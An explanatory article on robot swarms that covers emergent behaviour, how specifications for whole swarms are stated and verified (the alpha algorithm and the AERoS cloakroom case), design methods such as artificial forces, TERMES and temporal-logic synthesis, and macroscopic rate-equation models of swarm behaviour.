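# Predicting and verifying the collective behaviour of autonomous swarms

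## Swarms, emergent behaviour and the meanings of predictability

A robot swarm is a group of autonomous machines that coordinate by local sensing and communication, without a central controller. The idea comes from ant colonies, fish shoals and starling flocks, in which many animals move together without a leader. Engineers have built laboratory swarms since the early 2000s, and Harvard researchers ran a swarm of 1,024 small robots in 2014. Proposed uses include planting seeds, finding missing people and saturating an enemy's air defences.

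Each member runs a local rule, or controller, which is a program that turns what it senses and the messages it receives into action. The user nearly always wants something from the group as a whole, such as covering a field or staying together. An emergent behaviour is a property of the whole swarm that arises from interactions and is not written into any member's controller. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) treats emergent behaviour as a narrower class than collective behaviour, limited to patterns that come from local perception, decentralised interaction and feedback between robots and their surroundings, which excludes collective behaviours such as choreographed formations.

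Engineers call the relation between the members' rules and the behaviour of the whole swarm the micro-macro link. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) concluded that there seemed to be no general method for explaining this link. This makes assurance hard, because an inspector can read every line of a controller, find no fault, and still not know what a hundred copies will do together.

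### A rule without cohesion in it

The alpha algorithm is about the simplest case. Winfield, Sa and colleagues, in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, describe it for robots with short-range radio and collision sensors of still shorter range. Each robot regularly broadcasts an "I am here" message and counts the neighbours it hears. It then acts on that count and a fixed threshold, α:

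1. By default, the robot moves forward.
2. When its count of neighbours falls below α, it turns back 180 degrees.
3. When it regains enough neighbours, it makes a random turn and moves forward again.

A separate avoidance behaviour takes over near an obstacle. The random turn is meant to stop the swarm collapsing in on itself. An earlier paper, *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* by Winfield, Sa and colleagues, describes the robot as sending a query and counting the replies, which is equivalent as long as no message is lost.

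Robots running this rule tend to stay together, even in unbounded space. Raising α makes the swarm smaller and more tightly connected, and lowering it makes the swarm larger and looser. The rule contains no instruction to stay together, only a count, a threshold and two kinds of turn. The controller has no variable for the swarm's centre, size or shape, and a robot needs no information about its own position or any other robot's. The swarm stays together because robots repeatedly turn back after losing their neighbours. A robot that has just lost its neighbours has usually just crossed the edge of radio range, so turning back returns it to them if they have not moved far in the meantime.

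Testing one robot alone would never reveal that reversing can send it away from the group. In the simplified version that Winfield and colleagues formalise, with α = 1, a robot that starts out of everyone's range reverses direction once and then drives straight until it meets another robot. This takes it towards the group if it was facing away, but if it was already facing the group, it drives away, possibly for good.

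So cohesion has to be stated separately as a specification, which is a statement of required or forbidden behaviour precise enough to check. "The swarm stays together" is not yet precise enough. Winfield and colleagues offer two candidates. The weaker requires that there keep being moments, without end, when every robot has at least one other within radio range. The stronger requires that, from some moment on, every robot always has at least k others within range. Even the stronger one allows the swarm to split. With twelve robots and k = 3, three separate groups of four satisfy it, however far apart the groups drift. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the alpha algorithm can split a swarm like this. They also have to assume that the robots start out connected.

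Verification means checking that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system does what is needed in its real setting. A proof that the alpha algorithm meets the stronger statement would be a successful verification, but validation would still fail if a user needed one group and got three.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a process for assuring swarm safety, applies validation and verification to a swarm that stores and returns jackets at public events. For validation, a safety engineer reviewed the requirements and the team tested all but one of them in a 3D simulator. The exception was the requirement that people nearby carry devices that send their location to the robots. Verification then compares the swarm's algorithm with the requirements. The simulator reproduced a laboratory space of 4 metres by 4 metres, but the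 intended events have between 50 and 10,000 attendees. Much of the validation, in the full sense, therefore remained to be done, and the process leaves room for it in a later stage of trials on the deployed system.

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) includes a survey of 330 papers presenting new methods for swarm control, verification or task management. Only 8% of the papers included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% included one with more than three aircraft. Most of the others relied on simulation or on indoor experiments where cameras gave each robot precise position data that it would not have outside.

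### Telling a swarm from a crowd of drones

Watching machines move is not enough to determine whether they are a swarm. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) starts with three pictures: 75,000 rubber ducks floating down a Chicago river, a drone show forming the image of a bird, and a flock of starlings. Most people say the starlings are a swarm and the ducks are not, but they disagree about the drone show. Engineers are more likely than biologists to call it a swarm, because engineers tend to judge the result while biologists ask what process produced it.

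Vega and Nowzari side with process, and they give a good example. Six points move round a circle, evenly spaced and at constant speed. They might be fixed to a turning wheel, or they might be loose objects carried round by the same current. They might also be robots with a one-bit sensor, each turning one way when it sees another robot and the opposite way when it doesn't, or robots with a controller designed to hold a spaced ring around a target. An observer who records only positions cannot tell these apart. But if one member were lost, the wheel and the current would carry the others round as before, while the robots with sensors might rearrange themselves.

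Of the four, only the robots with the one-bit sensor meet all of Vega and Nowzari's criteria, which include agency in each member, local interaction and the absence of a leader. Excluding the designed ring is debatable, because its robots also coordinate by sensing one another. It seems more natural to call them a swarm whose circling is not emergent, since their controller already specifies the circle.

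The number of drones does not show whether they form a swarm. SlashGear's *What Is A 'Jellyfish' Drone Swarm* reports a record display of 33,615 drones in May 2026, but drones in such shows generally fly pre-planned paths. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), the Ukrainian writer Artem Veselov calls a hundred drones launched together on pre-programmed routes a large salvo, not a swarm. He argues that Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones fit that description because there is no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets after losses. The lack of public evidence does not prove that they don't, but this is the right evidence to ask for. Ukraine's Spiderweb operation of June 2025 struck Russian bomber bases with 117 drones, coordinated through eighteen months of human planning. Veselov contrasts both with a system from the Ukrainian firm Swarmer, in which an operator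 sets the mission and the area while the drones divide up the roles and adjust to losses. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* gives 25 drones as the largest number that Swarmer says it has tested.

The same article describes a borderline case, the Russian V2U attack drone. Each V2U has a different wing colour, which marks its place in a queue for targets. If the second drone sees the first miss its target, it takes over that target. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may jump the queue and lead its followers to do the same. This swarm is very crude, but its members sense locally and react to one another, so it can fail in a way that no test of a single drone would expose.

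Official usage is looser. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, counts predefined flight paths and control from a single ground station among the ways of commanding a swarm. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes swarms as the software and hardware that let one operator control many platforms. This usage may be adequate for procurement, but for assurance it groups together systems that need different evidence. Engineers can check fixed flight paths before launch, but they have no such plan to check for a swarm in the stricter sense.

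There is a case against drawing the line sharply. *Towards applied swarm robotics* argues that a narrow definition of the field has restricted its applications. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, go further and propose that swarming is a mode that a system enters. Their fleet follows a central planner while conditions allow and falls back on local rules when, for instance, the radio link breaks or the planner can no longer keep up. They propose this partly for assurance, because in their view pure swarms give up the formal verifiability that industrial certification demands.

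This seems right, and the narrow definition can accommodate it by applying to the mode instead of the machine. But a hybrid's swarming mode still has to be assured, along with its planned mode and the switch between them. Zhou and Hunt also let different regions of one fleet be in different modes at the same time, which adds combinations that a purely planned or purely swarming fleet does not have.

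### Four things that can be predictable

People who call swarms unpredictable, or deny it, often have different things in mind. At least four are worth separating:

1. Each member's path: where a particular machine will be at a particular time.
2. The distribution of the whole: what share of the members will be in each place or state.
3. A limit that is never crossed, such as a minimum separation, a boundary or a top speed.
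4. The consequences that a responsible human can foresee when deciding to launch.

A swarm may be predictable in one of these senses but not the others. The alpha algorithm's random turns make individual paths unpredictable, but a designer can predict the group's general spread from α well enough to tune it. There is no guaranteed limit on splitting. The consequences are also hard to predict because the rule doesn't tie the swarm to a location. Its operator can expect a compact group but have little idea which field it will be in after an hour.

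The jacket-handling robots can obey a limit even when forecasts of their movements fail. One requirement caps a robot's speed at 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of an attendee. If every robot reliably enforces that cap, it holds wherever the robots are. A forecast of the distribution, however, doesn't provide a limit. Even if an average of 5% of the robots are stationary, several may at some point be stationary in the same doorway.

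A planner who knows the paths weapons will take may still be unable to foresee the consequences. In a salvo, the planner may know every route to the metre but not who will be at the target when the weapons arrive (the law on reviewing weapons has its own tests for this). Conversely, someone who sends a swarm to search a valley can foresee the result without knowing which drone will search which gully.

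Limits on a swarm's behaviour can be predictable even when its exact paths are not. A speed cap, for example, can hold in every possible run, including runs that surprise everybody. Vega and Nowzari report an argument from the literature that if emergence means surprise, then predicting it is a contradiction, and the only way to find out what a swarm will do is to run it. That may often be true of exact paths, but it does not follow for limits. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reason similarly about human control. They consider direct control of each member impossible and counterproductive, but instead of accepting that control is lost, they conclude that human involvement must shift to the swarm as a whole. In effect, they give up on predicting paths and base control on the other kinds of predictability, which is reasonable only if someone can establish those.

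Three things make a swarm's collective behaviour hard to predict. Interaction effects arise because members react to one another, so one error can spread through the group, as it does down the V2U's queue. Sensitivity to starting conditions means that a small difference, such as which way a stray alpha robot is facing, can lead the same rules to opposite results. Adversaries choose the jamming, false sensor data or spoofed commands that do the most harm, so failure rates from trials without an opponent may be a poor guide to operations against one.

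### Why standards for single robots fall short

Abeywickrama and colleagues found that existing robot safety standards, including ISO 13482 for service robots and ISO 10218 for industrial ones, address the individual robot and do not cover safety, or any similar property, that arises at the level of the swarm. The jacket-handling swarm helps show why. An inspector can check some of its requirements on a single robot, such as the requirement that each weigh less than 3 kilograms. But the limit on approaches to humans applies to the swarm as a whole: the robots must *collectively* come within 2 metres of a human fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds of faultless operation. If fifty robots each passed an individual test with nine approaches, they could make 450 between them.

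Tightening the test for individual robots does not always help. Another requirement is that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery site at a given time, where standing still means not moving for more than 10 seconds. A companion requirement is that each robot moves at least once every 100 seconds. Every robot could meet the companion requirement while all of them stood still at the same time for 90 seconds, blocking the route to an exit.

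Existing standards also tend to assume that development runs from requirements through design and implementation to testing. Abeywickrama and colleagues think this process is unlikely to suit emergent behaviour. Engineers normally divide a requirement on the system into requirements on its parts, but to do this correctly for a swarm, they would already need to understand the micro-macro link. In their own process, Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore start with hazards of the whole swarm, such as a blocked path through the cloakroom, and write the first safety requirements at that level.

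## Stating what the swarm must do and finding local rules that achieve it

The jacket-handling swarm comes with a long list of numerical requirements. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote them to illustrate AERoS, which they adapted from University of York guidance on assuring machine learning. AERoS has six stages, and engineers can return to an earlier one when a later one exposes a problem:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers identify the hazards of the whole swarm, describe the robots and their surroundings, and set safety requirements before anyone chooses an algorithm.
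2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable limits and validate them.
3. **Data.** They decide what each robot may know and what the tests must cover. A cloakroom robot can store 2 gigabytes and has access to another robot's data only within 5 metres.
4. **Design.** They write or evolve a local rule and test it against performance measures such as the delivery rate.
5. **Verification.** They check the rule against the limits from the second stage, choosing a method to suit each one. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest physical or simulated tests for broken wheel motors, whose dynamics are hard to model, and a probabilistic model for time spent standing still.
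6. **Deployment.** They list the differences they expect between tests and real use, then try the swarm in realistic settings with a way to shut all of it down in an emergency.

Each stage also produces a structured argument linking a safety claim to its evidence. Together the six arguments make up the safety case, the document that a reviewer would examine.

### Limits for a healthy swarm and a faulty one

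The requirements on performance, adaptability and human safety distinguish a swarm without faults, a swarm with specified faults, and the worst case. These are the main limits:

| Measure | No faults | 10% of robots lose all communication | 50% of robots have motor faults in half their wheels | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions above 0.5 m/s in a day | Fewer than 1 | Less than 0.1% increase | Less than 0.1% increase | Fewer than 2 |
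| Robots stationary outside the delivery site | Under 10% | Less than 10% increase | Less than 10% increase | Under 20% |
| Approaches within 2 m of a person in 1,000 seconds | Fewer than 10 | Less than 10% increase | Less than 10% increase | Fewer than 20 |

The original list gives no condition for the 20% limit, but that limit would be redundant beside the 10% limit unless it was meant for a faulty swarm.

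The limits are separate because faults are normal in a large swarm. If each robot independently has a 1% chance of developing a fault during an event, a swarm of 100 has a 63% chance of at least one. A routine fault could put the swarm in breach of a single strict limit, while a single loose limit could allow a serious collision every day even with nothing broken. The two middle columns limit how far a given fault may degrade the whole swarm, so they test whether the healthy robots compensate for the broken ones or get in one another's way.

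Some of these limits are hard to apply as written. A swarm that meets the first one has less than one serious collision a day. If such collisions happen at random, distinguishing a 0.1% increase from chance would take roughly eight million days of operation with the fault and as many without it. Nobody could run that test on real robots, and it would be difficult even in simulation.

The limit on stationary robots is hard to meet in small swarms. If fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary to begin with, a 10% increase in their number is less than 1% of the swarm. In a swarm of 100 or fewer, this means no more robots may stop, even though half of them have lost half their wheels. Abeywickrama and colleagues may have meant ten percentage points, or an average over time. Either would be easier to meet, but a tester needs to know which limit they intended.

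### Where the thresholds come from

Abeywickrama and colleagues say they based their numbers on the hazard, the metrics available for assessing it, and what is realistic given the robots' specification, but they don't show how they reached any particular value. The last consideration warrants caution, because what a robot can achieve may be quite different from what the people around it should have to accept.

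Take collisions. A 3-kilogram robot carrying the heaviest permitted load, 2 kilograms, and moving at 0.5 metres per second has about 0.6 joules of kinetic energy, roughly that of a 1-kilogram bag dropped from 6 centimetres. An engineer could compare this with data on injuries to an adult's ankle or a crawling child's head, and argue for a threshold from there. The cloakroom requirement says only that the collision force must be within acceptable bounds, without giving a force. (It also states its limit on acceleration in metres per second, which is a unit of speed.)

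Engineers must repeat simulations "a sufficient number of times" and in environments "representative" of real use, but they have to judge what those words mean. They also choose which hazards to include, and a hazard that nobody thought of gets no threshold. All safety engineering has this problem, but AERoS at least requires engineers to log their assumptions and justify their choices so that a reviewer can challenge them.

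The robots' specification may also be a poor guide to what they can do. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* describes field experiments with a safety method that had previously been validated only in simulation. The method's effectiveness depended heavily on the hardware, and the researchers concluded that full-scale deployment would first require extensive real-world experimental data. Thresholds probably need such data too, so a "realistic" threshold should be based on measurements of the actual robots in a place similar to where they will operate.

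Abeywickrama and colleagues also leave a worked example of the entire AERoS process to future work. A follow-up on the cloakroom, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), found violations of the required properties in simulation and on real robots, and its next step was to improve the swarm's behaviour. But AERoS doesn't prescribe how to find a better local rule. Its design stage accepts a rule inspired by nature, designed by hand or evolved by a computer, as long as the resulting swarm meets the limits.

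### From rules to behaviour, and back

One of the simpler cloakroom requirements shows why finding local rules is difficult. No more than four robots may be asking a trained human for help at any time. A central controller could count the requests, but a robot in this swarm can only hear others within 5 metres. In the laboratory, which measures less than 6 metres from corner to corner, that range covers almost the whole swarm. In a hall for 10,000 people, a robot that gets stuck may be too far away to hear that four others are already waiting for help. Robots could relay the count, but that takes time, and two robots could ask at the same moment because neither had yet heard about the other.

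The micro-macro link poses two problems. The forward problem is to predict what the swarm will do from its local rules. This is hard in general, but an engineer can at least run a simulation and look. The inverse problem is to find local rules that produce a desired behaviour. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, called forward prediction a key open challenge and the inverse problem even less well understood. Twelve years later, *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* still treats understanding and regulating the link as a central challenge.

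There are too many possible rules to solve the inverse problem by simulating each one. Suppose a robot has four yes-or-no sensors and a choice of four actions. The sensors can give 16 combinations of readings, and a rule assigns an action to each, so there are 4¹⁶ possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Testing each rule would take many runs, with different starting positions and numbers of robots. Giving the robot memory or letting it send messages would increase the number of possible rules further.

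More than one rule can achieve a desired behaviour. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that capping the robots' speed or giving them a camera to detect obstacles might keep collisions within a set limit. The two approaches could do equally well in tests but fail under different conditions, since the camera is of little use in the dark and the speed cap may not help much if a robot's brakes fail. An assessor therefore can't infer the rule from good behaviour and has to ask for it along with the results.

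There may also be no rule that works on the available robots. *Swarmrobot.org* (2011), an account of an open-hardware project for very small robots, gives the example of a robot that finds something and broadcasts "come to me". The rule is fine, but a robot that receives the message can't follow it without being able to work out where it came from.

*Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) describes the field's progress using Ackoff's three levels of complexity from the 1970s: a puzzle, a problem and a mess. In this account, researchers began by solving particular puzzles, automatic design (in which software searches for the rule) is now providing tools for the more general problem, and large swarms in real-world settings remain a mess. The approaches below, in which people design the rule or derive it from a stated goal, mostly solve puzzles, because each works for a certain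 kind of task.

### Trial and error

The most common approach is to write a plausible rule, simulate it, see what goes wrong and change it. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, say that developers often build swarms this way, from the bottom up. The cloakroom swarm's designers, for example, added an explicit "drop-off" state to the robots' controller after feedback from the engineers verifying it. They then decided that in future both groups would review the controller's states before anyone built a simulation.

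Trial and error has lasted because it works for any task that somebody can simulate. *Swarm-Inspired Controllers*, a 2025 comparison of four hand-designed rules for moving flat objects of various shapes, found decentralised control comparable to a centralised baseline in positioning, orientation and tolerance of failed actuators. These results come from simulation, and the method does not guarantee that they will hold for shapes that weren't tested or for larger swarms.

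One improvement is to map systematically which combinations of settings produce which behaviours, as *Indirect Swarm Control* (2023) proposes. A designer can then solve the inverse problem by searching the map, for example to find how many robots a behaviour needs, without running new simulations. This helps only if the map includes the wanted behaviour, and it covers just one family of rules and a few settings.

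### Artificial forces between members

In another approach, based on physics, the designer imagines a spring between each pair of neighbouring robots. The spring pushes them apart when they are closer than some distance d and pulls them together when they are further apart. Each robot adds up the forces from its neighbours and moves in the resulting direction. The designer can then apply the mathematics of real springs to the swarm.

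Let U be the total energy stored in all the imaginary springs, and let each robot's velocity be the direction in which U falls fastest as that robot moves:

vᵢ = −∂U/∂xᵢ

Then U changes at the rate

dU/dt = −Σ |vᵢ|²

which is never positive. So the energy can only fall or stay the same, whatever the number of robots. If the designer also makes the repulsion strong enough that the energy of a pair would become infinite at zero distance, then no two robots can ever reach zero distance, because the swarm started with finite energy and can't gain any. (Real robots have width, so the designer would put the infinite value at the distance where they touch.)

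This local rule gives a guarantee about the whole swarm, and it suits tasks such as spreading out evenly or keeping a set spacing. It doesn't guarantee the intended shape, because the swarm may settle into an arrangement with a hole in it, where any small movement would raise the energy. If the forces fall to zero at the edge of sensing range, two groups that start too far apart will never join. The calculation also assumes that robots measure distances perfectly and can move immediately in any direction, but a two-wheeled robot has to turn first.

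In *Experimental capabilities and limitations of a position-based control algorithm for swarm robotics*, Zheng, Huepe and Han (2020) used small wheeled robots called e-pucks to test a related rule that uses only the positions of neighbours. They point out that on real machines even simple collective motion, such as a group travelling or rotating together, requires nontrivial algorithms, sensors and actuators. The energy argument is therefore a reason to expect good behaviour, but that behaviour still needs to be tested on the machine itself.

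### Property-driven design

Manuele Brambilla and colleagues proposed property-driven design in 2014 as a more disciplined version of trial and error. The designer first writes the required properties in a formal language, then builds a macroscopic model, which tracks how many robots are in each state, not individual robots. The designer revises this model until model checking, an automatic and exhaustive check of the model's behaviours, confirms that it has the properties. The designer writes the robots' controller only after this, using the model as a guide, and tests it in simulation and then on physical robots.

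One of their cases was aggregation, in which scattered robots gather in one place. A model might specify how likely a robot is to leave a group of a given size. Checking the model takes little effort, so a designer can discard an unworkable idea before writing any robot code. But the designer still has to invent a local rule that makes robots leave at about the right rate, and a robot can't necessarily tell how large its group is. The guarantee applies only to the model, so the designer must also test whether the robots behave as it predicts.

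Some researchers are trying to close that gap with formal methods. Farrell and colleagues describe a specification language called MAZE that supports refinement from the swarm down to the individual, where each more detailed description must preserve the properties guaranteed by the previous one. They also report a comparison of four other formal languages for emergent behaviour, in which none was sufficient alone.

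### Compiling rules from a target structure

Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal fully solved the inverse problem for one task. In their system, TERMES, small climbing robots build with foam bricks. A user supplies the shape of the structure, and a program called a compiler turns it into traffic rules before construction starts. Werfel and colleagues prove that any number of robots following these rules will complete the structure correctly, even though the robots don't communicate about the work or know what the others have built.

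The compiler draws a map of the structure as seen from above, marking the number of bricks that belong at each site and the direction of travel between each pair of neighbouring sites. A robot can climb only one brick at a time, so every site must lie on a climbable route from the entrance to an exit. A robot also can't force a brick into a gap between two others, so each row has to grow outwards from its first brick. To ensure this, the compiler rejects any map on which a robot could travel in a circle. It tries possible directions one after another, backing up when it reaches a dead end, until it finds a valid map or shows that none exists for the chosen starting brick. A structure may have many valid maps or none.

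Every robot gets the same map. It fetches a brick, climbs on at the entrance and follows the arrows. At each site it looks at the neighbouring stacks, and it may add a brick where it is standing only if:

- the site still needs one;
- every neighbour it could have come from is already taller than the site, or finished;
- every neighbour it could go to next is exactly level with the site, unless the finished structure will have a cliff between them anyway.

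If all three conditions hold, the robot moves forward one step and places the brick behind it. These checks prevent accidental height differences of two bricks, which would block the route.

The harder part is proving that construction never gets stuck with every unfinished site blocked by another. A blocked site is held up by a neighbour, which may be blocked by a neighbour of its own, and so on. The blocking site is lower if it is further along the route and level if it is further back. Heights along this chain therefore never rise, and the chain could close into a loop only if all its sites were level and each was blocked by the one behind it. That would require a circle on the map, which the compiler has excluded, so the chain must end at a site where a robot can add a brick.

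The theorem doesn't limit how long construction can take, and it assumes that robots carry out each step correctly. Werfel and colleagues tested that assumption by having one robot build a three-brick staircase ten times. It placed 27 of 30 bricks successfully and completed 341 of 342 alignments on top of a brick. Even so, they had to put it back on the ground and reset it six times in four hours, for reasons that included dust on a sensor and a fall from the structure. At that rate, a 100-brick structure would need about 20 resets, and probably more, since the robot would have to carry each brick further.

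According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, a robot that breaks or leaves does not affect the others. No robot has a job that only it can do, so the plan does not depend on any one of them. The claim is less clearly true on the structure, where robots wait for the one ahead to move on and a broken robot would block a single-lane path. Werfel and colleagues list complete breakdown among the serious failures that would need extra capabilities to handle.

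### Synthesis from temporal logic

Moarref and Kress-Gazit (2019), in *Automated synthesis of decentralized controllers for robot swarms*, accept a wider range of goals. The user divides the workspace into regions and writes requirements for the swarm and for each robot in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". Their example divides a single room into five regions, A to E. The whole swarm must repeatedly gather in A, some part of it must repeatedly visit B, and every robot must repeatedly visit E. No robot may ever enter D, and robots must never occupy B and E at the same time.

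Software then derives the robots' controllers:

1. It finds a plan for the swarm as a whole, such as moving everybody from A to B, then to E, then to C and back to A.
2. It checks what happens in between. A group can't move from B to E instantaneously, so for a while it would occupy both, which the user has forbidden. The software rules out that move and looks for another plan. In the example, the swarm ends up going through C to reach E, and later splits between A and B.
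3. It calculates the smallest number of robots that can carry out the plan. Some plans turn out to need an infinite supply of robots, and the software rejects them.
4. It divides the plan into separate ones for groups of robots, and adds points where groups must wait for each other. Without these, a fast group could enter B while a slow one was still in E.

In a simulated building with offices and laboratories, this method produced controllers for three groups of four robots in well under a tenth of a second. Larger workspaces could take much longer. Each additional region multiplies the worst-case bound on computing effort by 16, although Moarref and Kress-Gazit call the bound crude and expect less effort in practice.

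The resulting plans are correct by construction, so they need no separate proof that they meet the specification. This holds for navigation in a fixed, known workspace, provided that the robots' motion controllers carry them out faithfully. Chen, Moarref and Kress-Gazit (2018) applied the method to several physical swarms, using automatically generated motion controllers that avoid collisions. Robots avoiding one another can still deadlock, and the researchers offer ways to mitigate this but don't guarantee that it won't happen.

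Other versions guarantee different things, often with more central control. Kloetzer and Belta's earlier *Temporal Logic Planning and Control of Robotic Swarms by Hierarchical Abstractions* describes a swarm by its centre and spread, which lets the user specify cohesion, collision avoidance and staying within bounds. However, it needs centralised communication. Chen, Sun and Kress-Gazit, in *Distributed Control of Robotic Swarms from Reactive High-level Specifications*, handle formations that respond to events. They compute one plan centrally, and the robots then divide up the places in it through an auction among neighbours. *Automated Formation Control Synthesis from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) applies synthesis to formations of quadrotor drones and validates it in simulation.

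Strong guarantees tend to come from swarms whose robots are given much of the collective behaviour in advance. A TERMES robot carries a map of the finished structure, and a robot in Moarref and Kress-Gazit's swarm carries its group's share of a plan for everyone. Neither swarm has a central controller during operation. This approach avoids the micro-macro problem more than it solves it, which helps an assurer where the task allows it, but the swarm loses some flexibility. For example, if one of Moarref and Kress-Gazit's groups never reaches a meeting point, the others keep waiting.

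*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* names synthesis from swarm-level specifications as valuable future work. Moarref and Kress-Gazit's current method would be hard to apply to the cloakroom, because its formulas can express whether any robots are in a region, but not that fewer than 10% of the robots are standing still or that robots approach people fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds. Their workspace is also static, while people move around the cloakroom.

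## Predicting the average behaviour of the whole swarm

The cloakroom requirement is that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still, and it doesn't matter which ones do. Insurers make the same kind of forecast when they estimate, fairly well, how many drivers will crash this year without knowing which ones will.

Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, list what makes a single robot unpredictable: friction, battery power, noise in its sensors and motors, and chance meetings with other robots. Designers also add randomness, such as the random turn in the alpha algorithm. Much of this unpredictability cancels out across a large swarm, and quite simple equations can describe the swarm's average behaviour.

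### From a controller to an equation

An engineer can build a macroscopic model directly from the controller:

1. Draw the controller as a probabilistic state machine, with a box for each thing a robot may be doing and an arrow for each possible change, labelled with how often it happens. Several behaviours can share a box. Wandering, detecting objects and avoiding obstacles might all count as "searching".
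2. Replace the individual robots with the number in each box.
3. Write a rate equation for each box. The number in it rises as robots arrive and falls as they leave.

Counting the robots in each state takes far less work than tracking each robot. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* gives each cloakroom robot six states. A swarm of 100 such robots has nearly 10⁷⁸ combinations of individual states, but only about 97 million possible sets of counts. If the engineer needs only the average counts, six equations are enough for a swarm of any size.

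Suppose robots alternate between searching for objects and carrying them. Each searching robot has a 0.02 chance per second of finding something, and each carrying robot has a 0.01 chance per second of finishing its delivery. A search therefore lasts 50 seconds on average and a delivery 100 seconds. If S of the N robots are searching, then

dS/dt = 0.01(N − S) − 0.02S

The first term counts robots returning to the search and the second counts robots leaving it. The two balance when S = N/3, so in the long run a third of the swarm is searching. The equation can also be written as

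dS/dt = −0.03(S − N/3)

which means that the gap between S and its long-run value shrinks by about 3% each second. The time constant is 1/0.03, or about 33 seconds. If every robot starts by searching, the share searching falls to 58% after 33 seconds, 37% after 100 seconds and 34% after 150.

Nobody can tell what a particular robot will be doing ten minutes from now, beyond giving it a one in three chance of searching. The count is more certain. If the robots are independent, its standard deviation is √(N × ⅓ × ⅔):

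| Robots | Average number searching | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.2 | 19% |
| 60 | 20 | 3.7 | 6% |
| 600 | 200 | 11.5 | 2% |

In a swarm 100 times larger, the number of robots searching fluctuates by only ten times as much, so the fluctuations are a tenth as large relative to the swarm's size. With six robots, the average is a poor predictor of how many are searching at any one moment, and there is a 9% chance that none are.

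The method assumes that a robot's next action depends only on its current state and perhaps how long it has been in that state. When robots affect one another, the method also needs the mean-field approximation, which replaces the actual number of robots in each state with the average. For example, if searching robots help waiting ones, the rate of helping depends on the number searching multiplied by the number waiting, but the equation multiplies the two averages. If ten robots all search together half the time and all wait together the other half, the averages are five and five. The equation then predicts frequent helping, even though no robot is ever searching while another is waiting. The approximation works well when the counts stay close to a single typical value.

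### Tests against robots and simulations

The best-known test is an experiment by Ijspeert and colleagues in which small Khepera robots pull sticks out of holes in the floor of a circular arena. Each stick is too long for one robot to pull out alone. The first robot to find a stick lifts it halfway and waits for a set gripping time. If a second robot arrives in that time, it pulls the stick out. If none does, the first robot lets go and resumes searching. The experimenters used two to six real robots and four sticks, and put each stick back after it came out. They also ran a detailed simulator and a faster model that treated encounters as random events.

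Robots that let go of a stick too soon rarely get help, but if they hold on too long, most of them end up waiting and few are free to help. Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues, in *A Macroscopic Analytical Model of Collaboration in Distributed Robotic Systems*, modelled this with two states, searching and gripping. They calculated the encounter rate from geometry. A robot moving at 8 centimetres per second and detecting objects across a width of 14 centimetres finds any given stick in an arena of radius 40 centimetres about 0.02 times per second. In separate trials with two real robots, a robot was 35% as likely to grip a stick held by another robot as to grip a free one.

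With these inputs, the model gives a best gripping time when there are fewer than about 1.5 robots per stick. Above that ratio, waiting longer never worsens performance. For four sticks, the formula gives a best time of roughly 18 seconds with two robots and 31 seconds with four, and the threshold is just below six robots. The curves for two, four and six robots have the same shapes as those from the experiments. Lerman and colleagues claim only that the shapes match, and warn that predictions for groups this small are sometimes only qualitatively correct. A more detailed model by Martinoli and Easton, with extra states for avoiding obstacles and interference, matched simulations numerically in groups as small as eight robots.

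Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, studied robots that get in each other's way while collecting small pucks. When the robots only have to collect, a larger group does more in total but each robot does less. When they also have to carry the pucks home, crowding near the drop-off point adds to the interference. The review by Lerman and colleagues compares a model of this collect-and-carry task with simulations of one to ten robots and 20 pucks. An unobstructed trip home takes 16 seconds, and each avoidance manoeuvre takes 3 seconds. With ten robots, the model predicts that the trip takes about 54 seconds. Adding robots therefore shortens the job only up to a point, after which it takes longer.

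The model matched the simulations well, but the modellers had adjusted it to do so. In the simulations, avoidance took longer on average in larger groups because robots often needed several manoeuvres to get clear, so the modellers made avoidance time rise with group size in the equations too. The match is therefore weaker evidence than the stick-pulling result, whose inputs came from geometry and from trials with one or two robots. The best group size also depends on the layout. The arena had its home area at the edge, where crowding is worse. Sugawara and colleagues put home in the centre and found that the time needed by robots that didn't signal to one another kept falling in proportion as they added robots.

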